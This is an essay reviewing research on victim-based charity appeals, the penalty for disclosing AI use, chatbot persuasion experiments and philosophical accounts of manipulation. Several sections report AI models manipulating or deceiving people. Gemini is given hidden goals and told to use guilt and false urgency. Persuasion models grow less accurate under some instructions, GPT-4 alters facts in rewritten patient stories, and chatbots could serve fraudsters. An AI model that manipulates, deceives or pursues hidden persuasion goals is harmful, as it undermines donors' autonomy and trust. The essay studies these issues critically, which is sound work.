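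In the third experiment, 180 people said how much of a possible $2 bonus they would donate to WWF. They offered an average of $1.20 when the label said AI had generated the picture and $1.61 when it said a professional wildlife photographer had. The difference was barely statistically significant. There is also a problem with the reported standard deviations, 1.32 and 1.35, because the standard deviation of answers between 0 and 2 can hardly exceed 1.

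A bigger problem is that Baek and colleagues compared the AI label with a claim that a professional had made the picture, so people may have been rewarding the professional's work as much as punishing the use of AI. A charity that doesn't say how its picture was made might raise an amount between the two. The advertisement was also about wildlife, so the study provides little evidence about human victims.

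In their second experiment, with 360 people, the effect of the AI label on credibility depended on how people thought of AI. Compared with the photographer label, it lowered credibility by about 1.4 points among people who thought of AI as very much like a machine, and by 0.6 points among those who thought of it as more like a human.

### What people do when they know AI helped with the letter

The experiments suggest that disclosing the use of AI matters a good deal even for text. An AI label on a letter means something different from one on a portrait, because AI can write a true story about a real person. If donors cared only whether the victim exists, disclosure should matter less for letters than for portraits.

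Xu (2024), in *When Transparency Is Costly*, gave 601 people a medical fundraising story by either a human or an AI, and told only some of them who had written it. The AI's story aroused about as much empathy as the human's. When readers knew an AI had written the story, they felt less empathy and gave less.

Niu, Wang and colleagues also tested mixed authorship in *AI helps until you say it does*. Their fundraising letters were written by an AI, written by a person, or written by one and edited by the other. All increased donations by similar amounts when readers did not know about the AI. When the researchers disclosed the AI's role, the increase disappeared, even for letters the AI had only edited.

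That result is a problem for label design, because a charity worker who writes an honest letter and asks a language model to improve it seems to lose as much in donations as one who lets the model write everything. If so, disclosure gives charities no financial reason to keep people in charge of the writing. A more precise label, such as "written by our staff and edited with AI", might help, but only if readers care about the difference.

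There are exceptions. In experiments by Talhelm and his coauthors, people received 100 tokens, later worth real money, and could give some to a fictional sick girl. Chicago Booth reports that an AI openly presented as the fundraiser did well when it told her story in the first person. Song and Song (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?*, found that people usually considered AI-made donation ads less credible than human ones, but more credible when they contained concrete predictions about the future. They reason that people think of AI as good at planning and bad at feeling. If they are right, a sad story about a child would be among the worst things for a charity to credit to an AI.

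### Why disclosure costs money, and whether an explanation helps

Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026) ran several experiments to find the cause of the penalty. The philanthropy professor Russell James summarizes them in MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*. On Facebook, a note saying that AI had generated a charity's picture reduced clicks by about 25%. In another test, people read the same kind of appeal and learned that either staff or AI had written it. Those who learned that AI had written it were less willing to donate. They saw the charity as less authentic and thought it cared more about financial targets than about helping people.

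People gave less to a charity offering a canvas bag in return for a donation when it disclosed that it had used AI for the campaign. The same disclosure had no such effect when a company sold the bag and passed the money on to a children's charity. People seem to expect a company to cut costs, but they want a charity to put effort into appealing to them.

Disclosure no longer reduced willingness to give when the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children". *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), a set of four studies from Jinan University in China, found that an explanation about lower overheads only weakened the penalty for disclosure. It attributes the penalty to people's suspicion that the charity was trying to manipulate them.

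An explanation seems to help less when the faces are generated. According to New Neuromarketing, the most successful label in the experiments by Arango and colleagues was a request to help protect children's privacy, but it still left people less willing to give than real pictures did. In emergencies such as disasters, however, people accepted that the charity might have no alternative and responded about as well as they did to real photographs.

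Researchers have attributed the penalty to lost empathy, credibility and authenticity, and to suspicion of the charity's motives. These causes are hard to separate, because someone who dislikes an advertisement will probably rate it poorly on all of them. One clue is that giving donors a good reason for using generated pictures worked better in Zhao and colleagues' study than in Arango and colleagues', perhaps because a reason can remove suspicion about motives but can't make the child real.

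### What this means for honest and dishonest senders

In the earlier example of a charity that emails a million people, using AI to tailor its generic letter raised gifts from $30,000 to $33,000 and cost $1,000. If the charity disclosed its use of AI and gifts fell by 25%, as clicks did on Facebook, the tailored letters would raise $24,750. After costs, the charity would be $6,250 worse off than if a person had written one generic letter. A drop of just over 6% would cancel the benefit of tailoring.

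A charity that intends to be open about using AI may do better to keep it out of appeals, or to explain its reasons and hope that the explanation works as well outside the laboratory. The penalty for disclosure falls only on senders who tell the truth. A charity that says nothing keeps the extra $2,000, and so does a criminal who invents a child and doesn't intend to tell anyone.

Labels could help fraudsters, because readers who get used to honest charities labeling their generated pictures may assume that an unlabeled picture is real. Explaining why a picture was generated doesn't solve this, since a fraudster with no real child to protect can also claim to be protecting children's privacy.

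The case for disclosure is stronger than these figures suggest, because the experiments compare disclosure with cases where donors never find out that a picture was generated. Charity Right's experience shows that people sometimes find out, and that they may then suspect fraud. A charity that hopes to keep a donor for twenty years has more to lose from that suspicion than it could gain from one mailing. Nobody knows how much more, because measuring it would require following donors for years after they learned that a charity had misled them.

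It might also help to tell readers more than just that AI was involved. In a survey described in Give.org's *Wise Giving Wednesday*, 55% of participants said they would be discouraged from giving if they knew that an appeal used AI-generated pictures and no staff member had checked it for accuracy. A statement that the child is real, that her name is changed and that a named employee has checked the story would address that concern directly. A fraudster could copy the statement, but it would then be a specific false claim that somebody could investigate.

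A charity that does not disclose that its pictures are generated also puts other charities at risk. The Saltways, quoted by Civil Society, warns that news coverage rarely distinguishes between charities, so a scandal at one can reduce trust in the rest. Each charity therefore has less reason to disclose than charities have as a group.

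## Appeals made in conversation with a chatbot

A charity writing a fundraising letter has to guess what the reader will object to. If someone throws the letter away because they suspect the charity spends too much on salaries, the charity never finds out, and its next letter may fail for the same reason. A chatbot, like a fundraiser on the telephone, can ask people what they care about, answer the doubt about salaries, switch from a story about a child to one about a mother, and ask for money again.

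The chatbot's operator writes instructions that the donor does not see, such as which charity to promote and what tone to take. Each time the donor sends a message, the program passes these instructions and the whole conversation so far to a language model, which writes the next reply. The appeal can therefore become more personal as the conversation goes on, even if the operator knew nothing about the donor at the start.

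A chatbot can also reply to a refusal, and some people may find it harder to walk away from a polite conversation than from a letter. Dadic and colleagues (2025) registered a trial at the University of Bern, *Donations in the digital age*, to test part of this idea. They planned for about 519 people to give a donation amount in an online form, to a chatbot, or to a person in a live chat. They expect people to give more in either chat than through the form, because even a chatbot may make people care about the impression they make. The trial is due to end in February 2027.

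### Splitting a dollar with the Against Malaria Foundation

In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,952 Americans to split $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets and has a reputation as one of the world's most effective charities. Some people had a tailored conversation with a language model that argued for the malaria charity. Others read a fixed message that a language model had written, or had a control conversation. Compared with the control group, the tailored conversation increased the malaria charity's share by 46.6% and the fixed message by 28.7%.

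A second report, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, describes the same three groups and the same $1. It lists 1,949 participants and an effect of 45.9% for the conversation and, again, 28.7% for the fixed message. The two reports almost certainly describe one experiment with slightly different exclusions, so the second shouldn't count as a replication. This is probably also the experiment by White and colleagues that Caffier and colleagues cite in favor of tailoring.

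Both abstracts give percentages instead of amounts, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. An increase of 46% would be about 9 cents if the control group gave the malaria charity 20 cents, and about 18 cents if it gave 40.

The explanation also changed between the reports. The 2025 abstract attributes the result to personalization, and the other to compelling evidence. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the conversation differed from the fixed message in several ways at once. It was tailored, probably took longer, and let people raise doubts.

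Nobody in this experiment could keep the dollar, so any money the malaria charity gained came from the favorite charity's share. That may be a good outcome if mosquito nets save more lives, but the experiment does not show that a chatbot can persuade people to give their own money.

### Claude against professional canvassers

The experiment with Save the Children canvassers, mentioned earlier, is better evidence on that question because people could keep what they did not give. A revised version of the paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), puts the AI's advantage at slightly more than three to one.

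The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour. Each of 2,888 participants then had a typed conversation with a canvasser, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that talked about something unrelated. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards, each participant chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

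Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to Claude, and donors gave more on average.

Typing gave Claude an advantage. In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, AI messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Canvassers usually speak to people, which is much faster than typing, so Claude's lead might be smaller over canvassers working door to door.

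Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, and it outperformed the canvassers without relying on a victim's story. People still rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire, including stirring their emotions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suspect that these ratings partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so the ratings are weak evidence of which technique worked.

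About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much those people gave.

### Facts and political opinions

Researchers know more about how chatbots change political opinions than about how chatbots raise money. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved their ratings about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message by the same model.

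Each model received one of eight instructions at random, including to provide many facts and much evidence, to share personal experiences and build a compelling story, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. None of the other strategies, including storytelling, beat the simple instruction by more than 1.4 points, and some did worse. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, this would surprise many campaign managers, whose emails mostly try to provoke feelings such as fear, anger and hope.

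Tailoring added much less. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. This moved opinions by a further 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. But the untailored models could still respond to what people told them, so the result mainly shows that giving a model information about a person beforehand adds little once they are in conversation.

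The test of storytelling may have been weak, because a language model has no personal experiences and had to tell other people's stories or make some up. A charity's chatbot could tell the true story of someone the charity had helped.

Instructing models to use facts also made them less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Inaccuracy did not make the models persuasive, since telling one of them to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but inaccuracy did not seem to make them less persuasive either. In the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (*r* = 0.05).

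Software can also test replies before sending them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Few charities have tens of thousands of conversations to train on, but a company that runs chatbots for hundreds of charities might.

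### Playing the part of a refugee

Facts did much worse in a study of attitudes toward refugees. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, compared four kinds of conversation in three experiments with 1,358 people:

- In the interview, the chatbot asked people about their own views and values and offered no new facts.
- In the empathy conversation, it asked them to think about the fear, loss and uncertainty that refugees experience.
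- In the role-play, it put them in scenes such as leaving home or arriving at a border, and asked what they thought and felt.
- In the factual correction, it asked about their concerns and answered with data.

A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The table shows how much more each conversation changed people's support for helping refugees, in points out of 100:

| Conversation | UK (554 people) | Kenya (250 people) | UK, two weeks later (521 people) |
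|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | +2.9 | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Empathy | +3.6 | +5.6 | +1.3 |
| Role-play | +9.7 | +12.6 | +5.9 |
| Factual correction | +1.1 | +6.9 | +2.2 |

All these effects were statistically significant in Kenya, and all but the effect of factual correction were significant in the first British experiment. None of the effects measured after two weeks was significant. The last column comes from a separate experiment that did not measure people's attitudes beforehand, which made effects harder to detect. The role-play may have had a lasting effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

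Another group read a flyer of facts about refugees. The role-play increased support more than the flyer did in both countries, but the interview and the empathy conversation had no reliable advantage over the flyer, so conversation alone was not enough to outperform it. The role-play lasted twelve rounds, twice as many as the other two conversations, but Bashardoust and colleagues report that it still increased support after they accounted for length.

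People became more willing to help refugees, but none of the conversations reliably changed their general opinion of them. Greater willingness to help would be enough for most charities. However, participants in the study only answered on a sliding scale and did not give any money.

The results do not necessarily contradict the finding that facts work best in politics. The factual chatbot invited people to state their worries and then corrected what they said, which may have made them defensive, whereas the models in the larger study gave new reasons to support a policy. That chatbot also used a fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, and may have had fewer facts to offer.

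The role-play had no named refugee, and the participants supplied the thoughts and feelings themselves, so it was not quite a victim's story. Regulators who judge emotional appeals by checking whether the victim exists could therefore miss appeals of this kind. A chatbot can arouse sympathy for a fake charity by asking people to imagine fleeing their own home, without inventing a refugee.

### Guilt, fear and hidden goals

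A chatbot could also try to make people feel guilty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

About a third of the participants read cards with arguments mostly for one side. The others talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy or choose a riskier fund. For half of them, it had instructions to use manipulative techniques, which bypass a person's reasoning, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For the other half, its instructions contained only the goal and a warning not to invent information or deceive anyone.

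The researchers then checked whether people had strengthened or reversed their initial opinion in the direction of the goal. They also asked people for money and for a commitment in principle, such as agreeing to sign a petition or see a financial adviser. In the policy experiments, people could donate some of a bonus of $3, £3 or 180 rupees to a nonprofit that shared their final opinion. In the other experiments, they could invest a bonus in the strategy they had chosen or give up some of it for a trial of a supplement. The researchers revealed at the end that the nonprofits, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

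These were the reliable differences from the cards:

| Subject | Strengthened opinion | Reversed opinion | Commitment in principle | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots higher | Both chatbots higher | Both chatbots higher | None |
| Investments | Both higher, the manipulative one most | Both chatbots higher | None | Both chatbots higher |
| Health | Hidden-goal chatbot lower | Manipulative chatbot higher | None | None |

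The donations in the policy experiments are the closest thing here to a charity appeal, and the chatbots did not reliably increase them. This does not necessarily conflict with Claude's success for Save the Children, because Gemini's task was to change people's opinion of a policy, while Claude's was to get a donation. The cards were also a tougher comparison than a chat about an unrelated subject, because they contained arguments of their own.

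Another language model checked the policy conversations for manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the instructions asked for them, and in 8.8% when the instructions gave only the goal. This increase made no reliable difference to the results on policy. The frequency of manipulative techniques is therefore a poor predictor of how many people a chatbot will persuade, though it may still be a good measure of how badly the chatbot treats them.

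Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less change in people's opinions and actions, while turning people against a group and making them doubt their surroundings correlated with more change in opinion. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that guilt backfires. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many correlations without adjusting for how many they tested, so some may be due to chance.

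Even if telling people to feel guilty does backfire, guilt they feel unprompted may not. In the experiments by Arango and colleagues, people who thought a pictured child was real expected to feel guiltier about giving nothing, even though nobody had mentioned guilt.

Participants in India also differed reliably from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, the Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their opinions but more likely to commit money. A company that tests a chatbot on Americans and measures only their opinions could therefore badly misjudge what Indians will pay.

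### Whether a victim's story is the strongest tool

The political experiments suggest that a chatbot should argue with facts, but they may not show what makes people give. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, who could sign real petitions and direct money to the organizations behind them. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most action, or that providing information was what made people act.

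In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies with about 1,000 people each. One used vivid images and descriptions of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage. Others gave facts about the issue, explained what a single signature could achieve, or helped people plan when and how to act. The differences between the eight were small, so appealing to emotion neither helped nor hurt much compared with the other strategies, at least for petitions. The experiment provides less evidence about donations, because people were only deciding where to send 25 pence of the researchers' money.

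One likely reason for the gap between opinions and actions is that many people already agree with the cause. Someone who rates their agreement with "children should not go hungry" at 95 out of 100 can move up only five points, however good the argument. But they may never have given to a charity for hungry children, so a conversation can still change what they do. They may doubt that their money will reach a child or make any difference, or they may just not have gotten around to giving.

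Facts may help with those doubts if they describe what a gift would achieve, as Claude's did. The statistics in the Rokia experiments described only the size of the problem, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot should avoid numbers.

People may also react differently when they know they are talking to an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labeling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But charity appeals have often lost support when the use of AI was disclosed. Claude's 21 pence came from people who had not been told it was an AI, so a fundraiser that disclosed this might raise less.

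So far, there is little evidence that a victim's story is the most effective appeal a chatbot can make. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts on political opinions, an emotional strategy did about as well as the others on petitions, and a role-play without an identified victim did best on refugees. The most successful fundraising conversation relied on facts about impact. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot raises more money with the story of one identified victim than with the same conversation about a group. An experiment making that comparison, with as many people per version as the canvasser experiment, could reliably detect a difference of about five pence in the pound.

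A chatbot can open with a child's story and then answer questions about her village, her illness and the cost of treatment. An honest charity can use this to give donors more information than would fit in a letter, but a fraudster can also use it to immediately give suspicious readers the details they ask for. People's difficulty in telling true claims from false ones may then matter more than how moving the story is.

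### Getting people to start talking

Nearly all of these results come from paid participants. The British participants in the canvasser experiment received about £12 an hour. Their conversations typically lasted ten minutes, whereas most people who receive an appeal will spend less than ten seconds on it.

In the earlier example, a charity emails a million people and receives $30 from 0.1% of them. If it replaced its letter with an invitation to chat and 0.2% of recipients accepted, it would have 2,000 conversations, and half of them would have to end in a $30 gift to match the 1,000 gifts from the letter. The chatbot could be far more persuasive than the letter and still raise less money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion in general, noting that the number of people who see a message varies much more than how persuasive it is.

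A charity can avoid this trade-off by sending the letter as usual and offering the chat to people who reply or visit its website. These people have already shown some interest and may have a question they want answered before they give. William & Mary's Wren similarly writes to graduates and donors who already know the college. A fraudster has no list of supporters, but he can start thousands of conversations at once and loses very little when most people ignore him.

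## When a victim appeal counts as manipulation

Someone who collects money for an invented child and keeps it is committing fraud. It is harder to say when a real charity manipulates its readers, because almost every charity tries to move people. Suppose a charity runs children's clinics, and most of its patients have malaria. It could send any of these five letters:

- The typical story is about Grace, a real patient who had malaria and recovered, as most of the charity's patients do.
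- The rare story is about a real boy who had heart surgery. The charity pays for about one such operation a year, but the letter leaves this out.
- The composite is about a girl who combines details from several patients, as a note at the top explains.
- The invented girl is the work of a language model, but the letter presents her as a real patient. The donations do pay for the clinics.
- The matched story is Grace's again, but software has picked it for one particular reader because her own daughter died last year at Grace's age.

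Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the verdict on some of these letters depends on whose definition one uses.

### Four definitions

A common idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If bypassing reasoning means that people don't deliberate at all, hardly anything counts as manipulation. Guilt trips wouldn't count, and neither would any of the five letters, since readers can think about each one before giving. If it means any influence other than facts and arguments, too much counts, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for a job interview.

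Several philosophers therefore define manipulation as influence that makes someone's reasoning worse. Massimo Renzo, for instance, thinks manipulators deliberately interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Akbulut and colleagues used a similar definition when they tested Gemini. The rare story and the invented girl both qualify, because they lead readers to reason from a false picture of the charity's work.

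Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts, and should draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. For Noggle, manipulating people means trying to move one of these levers away from what the influencer considers its ideal setting, just as lying means saying something the speaker believes to be false.

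One of Noggle's examples is very close to a charity appeal. Someone vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering the importance it deserves. Noggle thinks this is not manipulation. But he does think charities manipulate donors when they fail to mention how much of the money goes to salaries and other overhead, because they leave out something relevant. By the same reasoning, the typical story is not manipulative if the charity sincerely thinks Grace's illness deserves the sympathy, but the rare story is manipulative if the charity knows readers will think they are paying for heart surgery.

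Another of Noggle's examples helps in judging the matched story. Jill is worried about losing her job. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs because she is easier to bully when anxious. A charity does much the same if it writes to a bereaved mother expecting grief to push her into giving more than she would think right. But if the charity believes she would especially want to spare other parents her loss, it considers her grief relevant to the decision, and on Noggle's definition the same letter is not manipulative.

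On Noggle's account, a fundraiser who honestly believes that his charity matters more than anything else cannot manipulate readers by making them feel the same. Noggle accepts this awkward consequence, but points out that sincere people can still do wrong in other ways. Others, such as Jason Hanna, would ask whether the emotion really is inappropriate, whatever the sender thinks.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. They think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, their control over their own choices, rather than to their finances. Online, manipulation typically works by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. The matched story is a clear example of hidden influence, because the mother knows she is reading an appeal but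 not why she received this one. Sending Grace's story to everybody is not hidden influence, because most people understand why charities write about sick children.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects to the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, because some manipulation is obvious. In an example he borrows from Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. The father has manipulated her even if she knew what he was doing. Klenk also worries that if a trick stops counting as manipulation once people notice it, governments may try to teach the public to notice tricks instead of stopping those who use them.

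Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. Manipulators want someone to do something, and they choose a method without caring whether it shows that person a reason to do it. The test is whether they would have used the same method even if it had shown no such reason. On this definition, even the honest letter about Grace is manipulative if the charity chose it only because it raised the most money. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling would count too, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong.

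A charity might use the invented girl in its letter because it sincerely thinks her story is the best way to show readers why children with malaria need help. Taken literally, his definition would not count this letter as manipulation, although the charity would still be lying.

### Comparing the five letters

The table shows whether each letter is manipulative under each definition:

| Letter | Makes reasoning worse | Moves a lever from its ideal (Noggle) | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
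|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical story | No | No, if the charity thinks the sympathy is deserved | No | Only if chosen purely for income |
| Rare story | Yes | Yes, if the charity knows it misleads | Probably | Usually |
| Composite | No | No, if the charity thinks the sympathy is deserved | No | Only if chosen purely for income |
| Invented girl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Matched story | If grief distorts the reader's judgment | Unless the charity thinks her grief is relevant | Yes | If chosen purely for income |

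The definitions mostly agree about the invented girl. They also agree that a composite can be honest if readers notice the note. If the charity hides the note in small print, most readers will think the girl is real.

The disagreement is greatest over the matched story, which would also be the hardest letter to send in large numbers without AI. Suppose the charity told the mother, "We chose Grace's story because you lost your daughter." The influence would no longer be hidden, but the charity could still be trying to use her grief against her judgment, and could still have chosen the story only to raise money. Telling readers how software selected a story therefore doesn't settle whether the charity should have selected it that way.

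None of the letters puts much pressure on the reader, but a chatbot that keeps asking after a refusal does. Many philosophers count nagging as manipulation, even though it is neither hidden nor deceptive. Noggle now tries to cover such cases with a broader theory in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). He thinks manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, and that people under pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgment. Someone who decides she cannot afford a gift, then gives $20 to end the conversation, has made this kind of mistake.

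### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs if the person then changes their beliefs or behavior in a way that is bad for them. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI mainly addresses outcome harm, since it covers only practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

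A test based only on outcomes would miss much of what is wrong with inventing the girl. A reader who gives $30 might have been happy to spend it on malaria treatment anyway, and the clinics do receive the money. The reader has lost very little, but the charity has lied to her. An honest appeal can also have a bad outcome, for instance if it persuades someone to give away money she needs for rent.

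*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers two arguments against manipulation that roughly match this distinction. One is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The other is that people usually know the most about their own lives, and manipulation replaces their choices with those of outsiders who know less.

The second argument is weaker for charity than for, say, a loan. Donors know best what they can afford, but the charity probably knows more about treating malaria, and the patients have far more at stake than either. So the objection to manipulating donors rests mainly on respect for them and on any damage it does to other charities and to public trust.

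### The argument that the effect exploits a bias

A critic could object even to the typical story. Suppose 1,000 children have malaria and all need the same treatment. Grace's name and face are no evidence that she needs it more than the other 999, so if they make people give more, those people aren't responding to a good reason. A charity that writes about one named child because doing so raises more money is profiting from its readers' mistake. Noggle's later paper *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* gives the critic some support, arguing that drawing attention to a fact is manipulative if it makes the fact stand out more than its importance to the decision justifies.

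The Rokia experiments also seem to support the critic. People gave Rokia less just after learning about the identifiable victim effect, which suggests that they did not approve of its influence on them. However, the failed replication makes this weak evidence.

The mistake could also hurt other people in need. A World Bank blog post on the "dark side" of the effect points out that the group that receives less may need the money more.

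The best reply is that a bias shows only that two responses are inconsistent, not which is wrong. Perhaps the people who read the statistics gave too little, because a figure of three million hungry people barely moved them. If so, the extra money Rokia received was not an error, as the critic assumes. Her story corrected a mistake, much like the vivid description of children in Rwanda.

Hobbs (2017), in *Nudging Charitable Giving*, defends emotional appeals on similar grounds. He argues that emotion is a necessary part of moral thinking, so removing it from an appeal does not necessarily improve judgment. His example is the statement that 25,000 children die every day from poverty-related causes. Someone who reads this and feels nothing has not obviously understood it better than someone who is upset.

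Hobbs accepts that very emotional campaigns can interfere with reasoning. He is more critical of methods that bypass thought altogether, such as signing employees up for regular donations unless they opt out.

A mental shortcut can also be a good rule, and someone who follows it may be reasoning well. Helping the child in front of you, for example, is usually sensible. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, makes this point about shortcuts in general, but he warns that people who design choices can rely on others' good reasoning to lead them toward the designers' own goals. A charity could therefore exploit its readers even if they make no mistake.

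The reply is convincing when a story persuades people who would otherwise have given too little to give more. It is less convincing when the story takes money from another charity that would have treated more children with it. The donor is then choosing between children in similar need, and Grace's name is irrelevant to that choice. The German Facebook experiment provides weak evidence that charities may compete in this way.

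If the identifiable victim effect is as small as the skeptics think, there is little bias to exploit. This matters for Susser and colleagues, who say that hidden influence is manipulation only if it succeeds. It matters less for Noggle, because he judges the attempt. In his view, a charity that tries to make readers feel more than it thinks they should is acting manipulatively even if nobody gives more.

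### Whether a good outcome excuses the method

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. One explanation is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is always a reason against it, but a stronger reason can outweigh that one. Even then, the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work equally well.

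A charity could defend the invented girl by saying that real children will die without the money. Hobbs offers some support for this argument, since he thinks the basic rights of the world's poor provide a strong initial justification for influencing donors in ways that people might otherwise call manipulative. But the charity can usually raise money honestly, by describing a real patient under a changed name or a composite that is clearly labeled as one. If the honest letter would raise $30,000 and the invented girl would raise $33,000, the lie adds only $3,000 for treatment. The overall gain may be even smaller, because some of that money might have gone to other charities, and donors who discover the lie may stop giving.

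A more emotional appeal may not raise more money. ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, summarizes research in which sad faces in charity advertisements increased both viewers' sympathy and their suspicion that they were being manipulated. The two effects canceled out, so donations did not change, and people thought less of the campaign. Their suspicion does not show that they were manipulated, since a photograph of a sad child can be honest. But a charity that justifies emotional appeals by their results needs to check that they increase donations.

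Donors also differ from the terrorist because they generally have a right to decide what to do with their money, while the terrorist has no right to keep the bomb a secret. Someone who believes the rich owe money to the poor will find this less persuasive, but would still have to explain why a donor owes it to this particular charity.

### Whether AI makes an appeal more manipulative

Using a language model to write Grace's story does not in itself make the letter more manipulative. If the facts are true and the charity would have been willing to write the same words, readers are no worse off. Using a model matters more when it invents a patient in place of a real one.

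MacQuillin (2022) argues in *The sweetest songs* that the ethics of a fundraising appeal should depend on whether the people it portrays have a voice in telling their own stories. An invented girl has no voice and cannot consent. A composite could also fail this test if no patient helped write it, even though it is honest with readers. So the lack of a real, consenting person mainly wrongs the people the charity claims to represent. It also affects readers, because a real Grace could have read the draft and objected that it gets her life wrong.

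When AI writes the appeal, it is also less clear whose intentions count. GPT-4 sometimes changed the facts when it rewrote patients' fundraising stories, although the researchers had not asked it to mislead anyone. By Noggle's 1996 definition, a charity that unknowingly sent such a story would not have acted manipulatively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to treat software that lacks human intentions. One could say that manipulation does not require intention, that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its designers are responsible if they took too little care.

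Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not even understand causes, let alone reasons. That argument is weaker now that a chatbot can explain in detail why someone might give to a malaria clinic. What the charity has asked the software to maximize matters more. If the software keeps whichever letter raises the most money, the charity is being careless by Klenk's test, because the software would keep that letter even if it gave readers no good reason to donate.

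The charity could avoid this by discarding every letter that is false, unrepresentative or uninformative before testing the rest. Its instructions to the software would also be some evidence of what it intended. Noggle doubted that anyone could usually establish what a stranger intended, so he thought society should rely on people's consciences rather than on punishment.

Tailoring can make an individual appeal more manipulative, as the matched story shows, because it helps the sender find a particular reader's weaknesses. It can also be harmless. For example, someone who has asked for news about malaria presumably wants to read about it.

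Tailoring can mislead people even if every story is true. Suppose the charity treats 10,000 children, of whom 100 are Christian, and its software shows Christian readers only Christian children. Those readers may reasonably assume that much of their money helps Christians, when 99% of the patients are not Christian. Each letter is accurate but misleads in the same way as the one about heart surgery, and no reader can see the problem from a single letter.

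If everyone receives the same letter, a journalist or a former nurse at the clinic can compare it with what the charity does and warn everybody else. When each reader gets a different letter, the nurse may see only an accurate one about a typical patient. She would have no reason to suspect that other people got a different impression.

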